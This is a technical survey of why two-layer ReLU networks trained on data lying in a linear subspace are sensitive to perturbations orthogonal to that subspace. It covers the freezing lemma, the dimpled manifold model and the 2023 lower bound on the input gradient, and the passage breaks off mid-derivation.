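# Two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in a linear subspace, and their sensitivity to perturbations orthogonal to the data

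## Data confined to a subspace and the network trained on it

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model that changes the model's prediction. For an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values, and the perturbation is a list of numbers added to those values, often too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes well-known cases in which perturbed images caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes and classifiers to label stop signs as speed limit signs.

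Researchers still do not understand well why ordinary training produces networks with this weakness, but they have proved parts of an answer in simplified settings. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a network with one hidden layer whose training inputs all lie in a linear subspace, meaning a flat sheet through the origin with fewer dimensions than the space around it. They proved that the network is highly sensitive in directions at right angles to the subspace, and that small changes in those directions can flip its prediction. They also proved that using smaller starting weights or penalizing large weights reduces the sensitivity.

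### Two parts of a perturbation

Let d be the number of input coordinates, so that an input x is a vector in R^d. The training inputs all lie in the data subspace P, which has dimension d − ℓ. The other ℓ dimensions make up the orthogonal complement P^⊥, the set of vectors at right angles to everything in P. A direction in P^⊥ is an off-subspace direction. (Many papers say "off-manifold", a manifold being the curved generalisation of a flat subspace.)

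Any perturbation δ splits in exactly one way into a part δ_P inside P and a part z in P^⊥, with

‖δ‖² = ‖δ_P‖² + ‖z‖².

If P is the floor of a room, δ_P slides a point along the floor and z lifts it into the air.

A change of label means something different in the two cases. Sliding along the floor can carry an image of a 5 to a spot where the 3s are, and there a new label is correct. Lifting cannot do this. Take an input x in P, a perturbation z in P^⊥ and any other point x′ of P. Then

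‖x + z − x′‖² = ‖x − x′‖² + ‖z‖²,

so the perturbed input is further than before from every possible example of either class. The squared distances all grow by the same amount, too, which means that the nearest training example stays the nearest. A classifier that simply copied the label of the nearest example would never change its answer under an off-subspace perturbation, however large. Melamed and colleagues accordingly count any label change that comes from z alone as an unwanted one.

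Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, reach the same view by imagining an oracle, roughly a human judge, who can label any image. Given enough data, a trained network's decision boundary approximates the oracle's where there are examples. Elsewhere the boundary is an extrapolation, and nothing in the training set constrains it to match the oracle's. In their example, a network labels two altered images of a 5 as a 3. One alteration stays within the data and is visible to a person. The other makes minor changes to the background pixels, and a person still sees a 5.

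This reasoning holds only if directions orthogonal to the subspace carry no information about the class. When the data lie exactly in the subspace, this condition is met automatically because every training input has a zero component in those directions. For real images, it is an assumption that is not always true.

### The network, the loss and the training

The network has one hidden layer of m units, or neurons. Its output is a single number,

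N(x) = Σ u_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩), summed over i = 1, …, m,

and the sign of that number is the predicted label, +1 or −1. Here w_i is the weight vector of neuron i, with d entries, and ⟨w_i, x⟩ is its inner product with the input. The function σ(t) = max(t, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output weight u_i sets how much neuron i adds to the total, and with which sign. The "two layers" are the w's and the u's.

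Before training, each entry of each w_i is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/d, which is the standard choice. Every weight vector then has length close to 1, and an input of length √d produces neuron inputs of order 1. Each output weight is +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability and stays fixed during training. Output weights are commonly drawn from a Gaussian too, but Melamed and colleagues give them all the same magnitude to simplify the analysis.

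Training uses r labelled examples (x_j, y_j), with each y_j equal to +1 or −1. The quantity q = y·N(x) is positive when the prediction is correct and grows as the output moves further to the correct side. The logistic loss is

L(q) = log(1 + e^(−q)),

and training minimises its sum over the examples. Gradient descent does this by repeated small steps, each one moving the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a random part of the examples at each step. The theorems cover both methods. Only the first layer moves. For a single example (x, y) and a step size η, the step adds to w_i the vector

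η · y · u_i / (1 + e^q) · x

if ⟨w_i, x⟩ is positive, and nothing if it is negative. Each step therefore adds multiples of training inputs, all of which lie in P, so the off-subspace part of w_i keeps its random starting value.

The set-up places no condition on the number of examples, their arrangement within P or their labels. It does restrict the network, which has no bias terms (constants added before the ReLU) and an output layer that is not trained. Both restrictions depart from practice. Haldar and colleagues later analysed a comparable network with biases and with both layers trained.

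If the trained network classifies every example correctly, its margin is the smallest value of y_j·N(x_j) over the training set. The margin matters because it indicates how large an output a perturbation has to overcome. The loss itself limits its growth: the derivative of L has size 1/(1 + e^q), which shrinks exponentially as q rises, so examples with a large q barely move the weights. Melamed and colleagues conclude that within any number of steps polynomial in d, training effectively stops once the margin reaches the order of log² d. (Their printed derivative has a stray factor q, which does no harm to the conclusion.)

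That estimate is useful for very large d but rather loose for moderate d. At d = 784, log² d is about 44, which is more than √d = 28. A margin of log d, about 6.7, is enough to reduce the derivative to 1/785. Melamed and colleagues stopped training at margins of 0.1 or 0.3 in their small demonstrations.

### Input gradient and flip distance

A neuron is active at x if its input ⟨w_i, x⟩ is non-negative. Write k for the number of active neurons out of m. Inactive neurons contribute nothing to the output, and nothing to its slope either, so the derivative of the output with respect to the input is

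∂N/∂x = Σ u_i w_i, summed over the active neurons only.

This vector is the input gradient, whereas the gradient used in training is taken with respect to the weights. A very short perturbation δ changes the output by about ⟨∂N/∂x, δ⟩, so the length of the input gradient is the maximum rate at which the output can change with distance. The length of its projection onto P^⊥ is the maximum rate for perturbations orthogonal to the data subspace.

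The flip distance of an input x is the length of the shortest perturbation δ for which the classifier's decision at x + δ differs from its decision at x. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) define the search for this δ as a minimisation problem in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. Their definition also allows side conditions, such as keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The 2023 theorems have no such condition, but they consider only perturbations in P^⊥. This restriction cannot make the flip distance shorter, so an upper bound on the restricted distance is also an upper bound on the distance over all directions.

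For a linear classifier, the flip distance is the size of the output divided by the length of the gradient, so an output of 2 and a gradient of length 4 give a distance of 0.5. A ReLU network is only piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions within which the same neurons are active, and the gradient changes abruptly from one region to the next. Croce and colleagues proved that the quotient is still the exact flip distance if it is no larger than the distance from x to the edge of its region. If the edge is nearer, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound on the flip distance, because the label cannot change before the edge and the quotient no longer describes the network past it.

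The quotient can be a very poor estimate of the flip distance, even for a network with a single neuron and a positive output weight. The gradient at an active point is u·w, which can be arbitrarily long. But a perturbation that pushes ⟨w, x⟩ below zero switches the neuron off, and the output then stays at 0. The output is never negative, so no perturbation produces the label −1. The quotient can also be too large. A neuron that is inactive at x adds nothing to the gradient there but may switch on a short distance away, so a small gradient does not guarantee a long flip distance.

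These cases are not rare. Croce and colleagues plotted the linear regions of networks with one hidden layer and found that, after normal training, the regions were too small to give a meaningful robustness guarantee. For the same reason, Melamed and colleagues treat the input gradient as a proxy and separately prove that perturbations which flip the label exist.

### How closely real images fit the assumption

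Principal component analysis is the usual test of whether data lie near a linear subspace. It finds orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them, and the cumulative share of variance shows how many directions one needs. Melamed and colleagues ran it on two standard image collections. In MNIST, whose handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each, 86 components hold 90% of the variance and 153 hold 95%. In CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have 3,072 values each, the corresponding counts are 98 and 216. *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) similarly reports, from visual inspection, that digits reconstructed from the top 50 or more components keep nearly all the visual information.

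So both collections lie near a subspace much smaller than the input space, but not exactly on one. The 698 directions outside MNIST's first 86 components still account for a tenth of the variance, and a training input with even a slight component in some direction can move the weights in that direction.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that the part of CIFAR-10 outside the first 512 principal components is useful for classification, even though it contains only about 2% of the variance. The variation in it is too small to be useful for robust classification. A label change caused by a perturbation in those directions would be harder to dismiss as a plain error than if they contained only noise.

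*Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of MNIST's pixels, a little over 8%, are zero in all 70,000 images. The unprocessed digits therefore satisfy the subspace assumption exactly with ℓ at least 65, far below the 698 that the 90% figure might suggest.

Intrinsic dimension is often reported alongside these measurements and can be confused with them. It is the number of independent ways in which the data vary locally, even if the data lie on a curved surface. Haldar and colleagues report estimates between 13 and 38 for MNIST and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10, depending on the method. Methods can disagree far more widely. For images of the digit 1 alone, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) lists values from about 8 to about 85, where the accepted range is 8 to 11. Data with low intrinsic dimension need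 not lie in a small linear subspace. A circle has one dimension but spans a plane, and a curve that winds enough can span the whole space. The 2023 theorems depend on the dimension of the linear subspace that contains the data, so the principal-component counts, which are several times larger, are more relevant.

### A running example

For example, let d = 784 and let the data subspace have 32 dimensions, so ℓ = 752. Melamed and colleagues used these dimensions in an experiment where they first projected the MNIST images onto 32 principal components, which makes the subspace assumption exactly true. Suppose also that half the neurons are active at the input considered and that inputs have length √784 = 28.

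An input of length 28 has pixel values of typical size 1. A perturbation of length 1 is under 4% of that length and, if spread evenly, changes each pixel by about 0.036. When pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, only an entirely white image has length 28. Images of real digits are shorter, so the same perturbation is a larger fraction of their length.

At the start of training, each weight has standard deviation 1/28. The part of each weight vector inside P has length about √(32/784) ≈ 0.20, and the part orthogonal to P has length about √(752/784) ≈ 0.98, so about 96% of each vector's squared length lies in directions orthogonal to the data. The input to each neuron has standard deviation 1, and the network's output has standard deviation about 0.7, regardless of the number of neurons.

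The linear regions are small here as well. With m = 100 neurons, the smallest off-subspace perturbation that switches a neuron on or off typically has length about 0.013. An output of 0.7 could reach zero within that distance only if the input gradient were longer than 50, but fifty active neurons, each adding a vector of length about 0.1, cannot produce a gradient longer than about 5. A proof that a short perturbation flips the label therefore has to account for the neurons that switch along the way.

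## 2016 to 2022: perturbations off the data, and weights that training never changes

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) criticized the two explanations researchers then had for adversarial examples in neural networks. The older one came from Szegedy and colleagues, who described the phenomenon in 2013. They suggested that misclassified inputs might lie among the others like the rational numbers on a line. A number picked at random is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange classifier.

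Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a mechanism for adversarial examples in 2014, and most researchers had come to accept it. If a linear function ⟨w, x⟩ of n pixels has weights of average magnitude a, changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the function by εan. The change to each pixel stays tiny while the total effect grows with n, so on this view a high-dimensional input and roughly linear behaviour are enough to cause adversarial examples.

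### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin replied that ⟨w, x⟩ also grows with n, so the change stays the same relative to the value it has to overcome. To check, they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST at 28 × 28 and 200 × 200 resolution, both with an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations of length 4.6 and 31, respectively. The ratio between these is close to 200/28, the factor by which the images had lengthened, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool relative to the length of the images.

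This objection holds for an enlarged picture, because the weights still match the picture's pattern. It doesn't hold when the weights are unrelated to the input, as in an untrained network. Then the positive and negative terms of ⟨w, x⟩ mostly cancel, so the sum grows only like √n, while the worst-case change still grows like n.

Their other counterexample used two classes of images. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was plain black in one class and plain white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Moving an image across the classifier's boundary turned the right half from black through grey to white, which changes the true class as well, so the classifier had no adversarial examples.

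In their own explanation, the data occupy a small part of the input space, and the decision boundary extends beyond it. The boundary can separate the classes perfectly and still lie close to the data if it crosses that part at a shallow angle. For example, suppose one class is at (−1, 0), the other is at (1, 0), and the classifier is the sign of x₁ + t·x₂. The outputs at the two points are −1 and 1 for every t, but the distance from each point to the boundary is 1/√(1 + t²), which is 1 when t = 0 and about 0.1 when t = 10. Tilting the boundary this way leaves accuracy unchanged, but a perturbation about a tenth as large is enough to change the predicted class.

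Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between a linear classifier and the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean. They showed that the boundary can tilt almost without limit along a direction in which the data vary little. They attributed this to overfitting. With weak regularisation, a linear classifier uses small accidental variations in such directions to fit the last few training examples, while strong regularisation brings it back towards the nearest-centroid classifier. This explanation applies only if the data vary at least slightly in those directions. If they do not vary at all in the second coordinate, as in the two-point example, the training loss is the same for every t, so something else must determine t.

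### The dimpled manifold

In 2018, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued from geometry, more explicitly than earlier work, that adversarial examples leave the data manifold, and that the number of off-manifold dimensions strongly influences whether they exist. Stutz and colleagues added in 2019 that adversarial examples confined to the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel built on both in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), and proposed an explanation of how training brings the decision boundary so close to the data. Melamed later led the work on the 2023 theorems.

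In their model, the boundary first moves very close to the whole image manifold, within a few epochs (passes through the training data). It then slowly develops shallow dimples, which take it just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other. Shallow dimples suffice if the output changes steeply in the perpendicular direction, and Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop such steep gradients because gentle bends are easier to learn than sharp ones. A short perpendicular step then crosses the boundary, and it looks like noise because it does not point towards images of the other class.

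They could watch this happen in low dimensions. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 4,000 neurons and fixed random output weights on points in a plane inside a three-dimensional cube, and the boundary settled onto the plane before the dimples formed. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. They noted that this distance was already quite small before training. It fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated.

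The main measurements concern the direction of the perturbations. For each image, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. Varying each number slightly gives a set of directions, which together span an approximate tangent plane. They then attacked a classifier by repeated small steps along its input gradient, and compared the length of the resulting perturbation with the length of its projection onto the plane. They also ran the attack with every step confined to the plane, and again with every step orthogonal to it. Shamir and colleagues report these results:

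| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length ÷ length of projection, random vector | 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length ÷ length of projection, adversarial perturbation | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Share of the effect due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Mean distance, unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
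| Mean distance, on-manifold attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Mean distance, off-manifold attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |

An attack confined to the manifold needs a perturbation about four to six times as large as an unrestricted attack does, while an attack kept off the manifold needs one that is barely larger. This is good evidence that the smallest successful perturbations are off the manifold. It is much weaker evidence that training favours those directions, since nearly all directions are off the manifold. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations were less perpendicular to the manifold than a random vector would be. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where they were more perpendicular, and the difference was small. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it, but that would not explain ImageNet.

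The rows of the table are also less independent than they look, because they all follow, more or less, from one fact about the direction of the gradient. If the classifier is roughly linear near the image and the attack follows the gradient, restricting the attack to the manifold should multiply the distance by exactly the length ratio. The measured factors are 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7, and the ratios are 3.68, 5.59 and 5.5. The on-manifold share of the effect should be one over the ratio squared, or 7%, 3% and 3%.

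The autoencoder is another weakness. Its reconstructions lie at an average distance of 2.1 from the original images for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 39 for ImageNet, so the images are much further from the approximate manifold than from their adversarial examples. The mean squared errors printed next to these distances imply smaller distances, but even those would exceed the perturbations for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The tangent plane may still point in roughly the right directions at the image, but the experiments do not establish that.

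The main rival account came from Ilyas and colleagues, who in 2019 distinguished robust features of an image, which people recognise, from non-robust ones, which predict the class but which people overlook. In their best-known experiment, they perturbed every training image until a network misclassified it, labelled it with the wrong class and trained a new network only on these images. The new network classified ordinary test images well, and they concluded that the perturbations contain real features. Shamir and colleagues interpret the result geometrically. If the original boundary passes a distance ε below the cats, each perturbation pushes a cat down by 2ε, to ε below the boundary. The new network learns to classify this displaced point as something other than a cat, so its boundary must pass above that point, in about the same place as the original. Shamir and colleagues regard the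 two accounts as complementary. Their model does not explain why a perturbation made for one network often causes another to misclassify the image, and they list this as the main open problem.

### Networks with random weights

Before training, the distance to the boundary is short for most inputs, not only for CIFAR-10 images. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that in most random ReLU networks whose layers become narrower with depth, most inputs x have an adversarial perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d. Bubeck and colleagues extended this in 2021 to two-layer networks with more neurons than input dimensions, and showed that a single gradient step finds the perturbation. Another proof from that year covers any constant number of layers. Some limit on depth is necessary, because a sufficiently deep random network can compute an almost constant function. Montanari and Wu removed the restriction on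 width in 2022 and allowed activation functions other than the ReLU. Theorists extended the results to random convolutional networks in 2025 and 2026.

In the running example, half the neurons are active, and each adds a vector of length 1/√m to the input gradient. The directions of these vectors are nearly independent, so their squared lengths add up and the gradient has length about √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. The output is typically about 0.7. Dividing the output by the gradient's length gives a flip distance of about 1, for an input of length 28. In a wide network, a step of length 1 changes the input to a typical neuron by only about 1/28, so roughly one neuron in a hundred switches on or off along the way, and the estimate still holds.

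This calculation depends on the weights being independent of each other and of the input. Training destroys that independence because it adjusts all the neurons to the same examples. It also raises the output at those examples and could shrink the gradient. A proof about random weights therefore does not show that a trained network is fragile. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that training can converge to a non-robust network, but their proof does not use the random starting weights. Extending the random-network argument to trained networks requires finding a part of the network that is still random after training.

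### The freezing lemma

Linear regression already has such a part. Write each input as a pair (p, z), with p in the data subspace P and z orthogonal to it, and fit the function ⟨a, p⟩ + ⟨b, z⟩. Every training input has z = 0, so with targets g_j the squared error is

Σ (⟨a, p_j⟩ − g_j)², summed over the training examples.

The training loss does not depend on b, so its gradient with respect to b is zero. Gradient descent therefore fits a and leaves b at its initial value. The derivative of the fitted function in the directions orthogonal to the data is b, so training does not change that derivative either. Training would also never change t in the two-point example.

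He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, start from this case and extend it to ReLU networks. For the two-layer network the derivation is short. By the update formula given earlier, the gradient of the total loss with respect to w_i is a combination of training inputs,

Σ c_ij x_j, summed over the training examples,

where c_ij = 0 if neuron i is inactive on example j. Let Π be the orthogonal projection onto P^⊥. Since x_j lies in P, Πx_j = 0. A gradient step with step size η therefore gives

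Π w_i(new) = Π w_i(old) − η Σ c_ij Πx_j = Π w_i(old).

By induction, Πw_i keeps its initial value throughout training, so these are the frozen weights. The same argument holds for stochastic gradient descent, which sums over fewer examples at each step.

The proof never uses the values of the coefficients c_ij. They depend on the loss, the labels, the output layer and any other layers, but they only set how much of each x_j to add. The lemma therefore holds for any loss and any depth, provided that the first layer is fully connected and the network receives the input only through it. He and colleagues state it for deep ReLU networks with biases and with every layer trained. Their lemma also covers losses that include a penalty λ‖θ‖² on all the weights θ. The penalty adds 2λw_i to the gradient, and the data contribute nothing to the frozen part, so each step multiplies that part by 1 − 2ηλ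 and it decays to zero.

Sensitivity to off-subspace perturbations can change during training even when the first-layer weights in those directions stay fixed, because later layers do change and can amplify the random values that the first layer passes on. He and colleagues analysed this in deep linear networks, which have no ReLU and compute a single linear function. Suppose this function has one coefficient for the data direction and one for an off-subspace direction, both starting at 0.1, and fitting the data requires a data coefficient of 1. With a single layer, the off-subspace coefficient stays at 0.1. With two layers whose initial weights are balanced, their equations give a final value of 0.27. The first-layer weight in the off-subspace direction stays at 0.266, but the output weight grows from 0.376 to 1.018 to fit the data, so the off-subspace coefficient, which is the product of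 the two, also grows.

Adding layers strengthens this effect, and in the limit of infinite depth the off-subspace coefficient grows in the same proportion as the data coefficient. If the data coefficient starts above its target, training shrinks both coefficients instead. Melamed and colleagues hold the output weights fixed in their theorems, so the off-subspace coefficient cannot change in this way.

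The lemma also shows that frozen weights cannot explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, a question the dimpled manifold model leaves open. Two networks with independent starting weights have independent frozen parts. In the running example, these parts are random vectors in 752 dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.04. A perturbation aimed at the frozen weights of one network would therefore have almost no effect on the other.

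### Optimizers that preserve the frozen weights

The lemma still holds with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running combination of past gradients, because a combination of vectors in P is also in P. Changing the learning rate over time, or clipping the gradient to a maximum length, only rescales the update. L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from past steps, also builds its updates from past gradients and steps if it starts from a multiple of the identity. Muon, a more recent optimizer, multiplies the matrix of first-layer gradients from the left by functions of that same matrix. This mixes the gradients of different neurons, which all lie in P, so the frozen weights still don't change.

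Adam, by contrast, can turn the update out of P, because it divides each coordinate of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. Suppose d = 2 and the data lie on the line through (2, 1). Every gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), but Adam's first step is a multiple of (1, 1), because the division leaves only the signs. With step size η, this step moves the weight vector about 0.45η perpendicular to the data. RMSprop and Adagrad rescale coordinates similarly and have the same effect.

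The exception is a subspace aligned with the coordinate axes. If the off-subspace directions are individual pixels that are always zero, the gradient in those coordinates is exactly zero, and Adam's rescaling leaves it at zero. The weights on pixels that are zero in every MNIST image therefore keep their initial values even under Adam. After projection onto 32 principal components, most off-subspace directions are mixtures of pixels, and Adam changes the weights along them.

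The movement need not be small. If P has a random orientation and the entries of the gradient are roughly Gaussian, about a third of the squared length of Adam's first step is orthogonal to P. In the running example, at Adam's common step size of 0.001, about 60 steps in a constant direction would move the off-subspace part of a weight vector by a distance equal to its initial length. Real steps change direction, so this is an upper estimate of the speed. Adam's additions depend on the data and could reinforce the initial values or cancel them, so the network could become either more or less sensitive.

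Changing the training data breaks the lemma more directly. For example, shifting the digits by a few pixels to get more examples makes some pixels nonzero that would otherwise stay black, so training begins to change their weights. Adding noise orthogonal to P has the same effect.

### Data with an offset

The lemma concerns a subspace through the origin, but many data sets lie in a flat sheet that does not pass through the origin. If the sheet is horizontal at height h, every data point has vertical coordinate h. Every gradient then has a vertical component equal to h times the sum of its coefficients c_ij, so training changes the vertical weights. Without biases, the remedy is to take P as the linear span of the data, which includes the direction of the offset. This adds one dimension to P and removes one frozen direction, a negligible loss when there are 752.

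Biases restore the missing direction in another form. The gradient for the bias of neuron i is the sum of the coefficients c_ij, and the gradient for its vertical weight is h times that sum. The combination

vertical weight − h × bias

therefore has zero gradient and stays frozen, even though both of its parts move.

In the three-dimensional experiment of Shamir and colleagues, all the training points had height 0.5, so training could change the network's vertical weights. Training also included weight decay. The steep vertical gradients may partly result from training, so the experiment does not test the freezing lemma, although its network closely resembles the one in the 2023 theorems.

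### The Bayesian version

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found the same mechanism in Bayesian neural networks in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), a year before He and colleagues. A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over a probability distribution on the weights, called the posterior, instead of using a single set of weights. The posterior is proportional to the prior, a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data, times the likelihood of the training labels.

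Suppose again that a pixel is zero in every training image. The likelihood does not depend on the weights attached to it. If the prior treats those weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior, so each posterior sample contains random values for them. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances is unchanged by rotating the coordinates, so the same argument applies to every direction orthogonal to the data. Izmailov and colleagues also prove the result for data in a subspace shifted away from the origin, where it applies to the combination of weight and bias given above. In these directions, a network trained by gradient descent without weight decay therefore resembles a single posterior sample, with the initial distribution in place of the prior.

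The usual alternative to averaging is to use the single set of weights with the highest posterior probability, called the MAP estimate. A Gaussian prior then acts as weight decay and sets the weights along directions absent from the data to zero. Izmailov and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST. In directions where the images barely vary, the Bayesian weights had almost exactly the prior distribution, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Both fully connected networks classified about 98% of clean test digits correctly. When Gaussian noise was added to the images, accuracy fell to 43% for the Bayesian network and 71% for the MAP network. Noise confined to the 50 directions of lowest variance lowered the Bayesian network's accuracy but had almost no effect on the MAP network's.

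That noise is far larger than an adversarial perturbation. It has a standard deviation of 3 per pixel, which gives it a length of about 84 over 784 pixels. The experiment shows that random weights in unseen directions can ruin predictions, but it does not show that a short perturbation would be enough.

Izmailov and colleagues also note that these weights stay at their initial values in ordinary training without regularisation. To test how this affects accuracy, they drew the initial weights uniformly from the interval between −b and b, with b ranging from 0.001 to 1. Smaller values of b gave better accuracy on most types of corrupted images. They also found that Adam did about as well as gradient descent for convolutional networks and somewhat worse for fully connected ones. They measured only accuracy on corrupted images, so their results do not show how far Adam moved the frozen weights.

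### How much the output can vary off the subspace

He and colleagues asked how far the frozen weights can change the output of a trained network. For an off-subspace perturbation z, let s_i = ⟨w_i, z⟩ be the amount by which it shifts the input of neuron i. Only the frozen part of w_i contributes to s_i. Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the squared change of the output, integrated over a cube of inputs in P, by a sum over the neurons. In simplified form, the contribution of neuron i is

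u_i² s_i² V_i + C u_i² |s_i|³ / (3‖v_i‖),

where V_i is the volume of the part of the cube in which the neuron is active, v_i is the part of w_i inside P, and C is the area of the cube's largest flat cross-section.

Where the neuron is active, its output shifts by u_i s_i, and squaring and integrating this shift gives the first term. The second term covers the strip of width |s_i|/‖v_i‖ where the neuron switches between active and inactive. The change in output rises linearly from zero to its full size across this strip, and integrating its square gives the factor 1/3.

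The printed theorem adds these contributions, which cannot be right in general. Two identical neurons produce twice the change of one, and so four times the squared change, but the sum only doubles. Multiplying the right-hand side by the number of neurons fixes the inequality. This changes how the bound depends on width but not how it depends on the frozen weights. For small perturbations, the bound is still proportional to their square.

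For deeper networks, Theorem 3.2 multiplies the bound by the squared norms of the weight matrices in the later layers. This works because a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so each later layer can stretch a change by at most the norm of its matrix. Corollary 3.1 inserts random initial weights with standard deviation ν. With high probability, the leading part of the bound is then proportional to

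(ν² + 1.6ν³) · n₁ n₂ ℓ,

where n₁ and n₂ are the widths of the first two hidden layers and ℓ is the number of off-subspace dimensions. Smaller initial weights give a smaller bound. He and colleagues describe the estimate behind it as by no means sharp.

In an experiment on a small regression problem with three data dimensions and two off-subspace dimensions, the squared variation grew with the squares of the frozen weights and the perturbation, as the bound suggests. Adding weight decay reduced the variation but raised both the training and test loss.

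Their MNIST demonstration used a trained classifier with 98.14% test accuracy. They took the direction in which the images vary least. The variance there is about 5 × 10¹⁶ times smaller than in the most variable direction, which is zero up to rounding error, as expected for a data set in which some pixels are always black. They altered the first-layer weights along this direction by hand. However large the alteration, the output for an unperturbed image of a 2 stayed the same. It changed only when they also moved the image along that direction. The training loss therefore does not depend on these weights, although the output for a perturbed image does. Because they put in the large weights themselves, the demonstration does not show how sensitive the network was with the weights it had kept from initialization.

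The theorems don't settle this either, because they are all upper bounds. They can guarantee that a network with small frozen weights is stable. But proving that a network with ordinary initial weights is fragile requires a lower bound on the input gradient, since the contributions of different neurons might cancel.

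## March 2023: the proof that the input gradient orthogonal to the data is large

On 1 March 2023, Melamed and colleagues posted a proof that training cannot make the neurons' contributions to the input gradient nearly cancel in directions orthogonal to the data subspace. They published it at NeurIPS later that year.

Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the network and training described at the start, with all training inputs in a subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, where ℓ is at least 1. Let x₀ be a point of P, let k be the number of neurons active at x₀ after training, and let Π be the projection onto P^⊥. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights,

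‖Π ∂N(x₀)/∂x‖ ≥ √(kℓ / (2md)).

The point x₀ need not be a training example. It can be any point of P, including a test image.

### Rotating the subspace onto the coordinate axes

The proof is easier to write if P is the span of the first d − ℓ coordinate axes. The off-subspace directions are then the last ℓ coordinates, and the frozen part of a weight vector is its last ℓ entries. Theorem A.1 of the paper shows that it is enough to prove the result in this special case.

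Let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that preserves lengths and angles, and choose it so that it carries P onto those axes. Now compare two training runs. One uses the inputs x_j and starts from the weights w_i, while the other uses the rotated inputs Rx_j and starts from the rotated weights Rw_i. Since

⟨Rw_i, Rx_j⟩ = ⟨w_i, x_j⟩,

the two networks have the same active neurons, the same outputs and the same loss on every example. Whenever a gradient step adds a multiple of x_j to w_i in one run, it adds the same multiple of Rx_j to Rw_i in the other. By induction, the second network's weights are always R times the first network's. The off-subspace gradients at x₀ and Rx₀ therefore have the same length.

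The second run starts from rotated weights, which have the same Gaussian distribution as freshly drawn ones. So the component of the input gradient orthogonal to the data subspace is equally likely to exceed a given length for the original data and for the rotated data.

### Why the active neurons are independent of the frozen weights

Write ŵ_i for the frozen part of w_i, and S for the set of neurons active at x₀. Projecting the input gradient onto P^⊥ gives

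Π ∂N(x₀)/∂x = Σ u_i ŵ_i, summed over i in S.

By the freezing lemma, each ŵ_i still has its starting value after training, so it consists of ℓ independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d. (The printed proof gives the variance as 1/√d at this point, but its final bound is the correct one for 1/d.)

This doesn't by itself determine the distribution of the sum, because S depends on training. If neurons with certain frozen parts were more likely to end up active, the frozen parts in the sum would not be typical Gaussian vectors. This kind of selection happens inside P even before training. A neuron is active at x₀ exactly when its weight vector has a non-negative component along x₀, so this component averages about 0.8/√d among the active neurons instead of zero. Training then adds further dependence on the data.

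This selection does not depend on the frozen parts. Because x₀ and every training input lie in P, the input ⟨w_i, x⟩ to each neuron at these points depends only on the part of w_i inside P. The outputs, losses and gradient steps therefore depend only on the in-subspace parts of the weights, the output weights and the data. If we changed the frozen parts and repeated the training, the in-subspace parts would follow the same path and the same neurons would be active at x₀.

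The two parts of a Gaussian weight vector are independent when training starts, so S is independent of all the frozen parts. Conditional on which neurons are active, their ŵ_i are therefore still independent Gaussian vectors.

Because of this independence, a fact about random weights still holds after training. The theorems on random networks require the entire weight vector to be random, but the 2023 proof allows training to change the in-subspace weights arbitrarily and activate any set of neurons, because these changes do not depend on the vectors in the sum.

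### The length of a Gaussian sum

Given S, the rest is a standard calculation. Every u_i is +1/√m or −1/√m, and changing the sign of a Gaussian vector with mean zero does not change its distribution. Each of the k terms contributes variance 1/(md) to every coordinate, so the sum has ℓ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance k/(md). Its squared length is

(k / (md)) · U,

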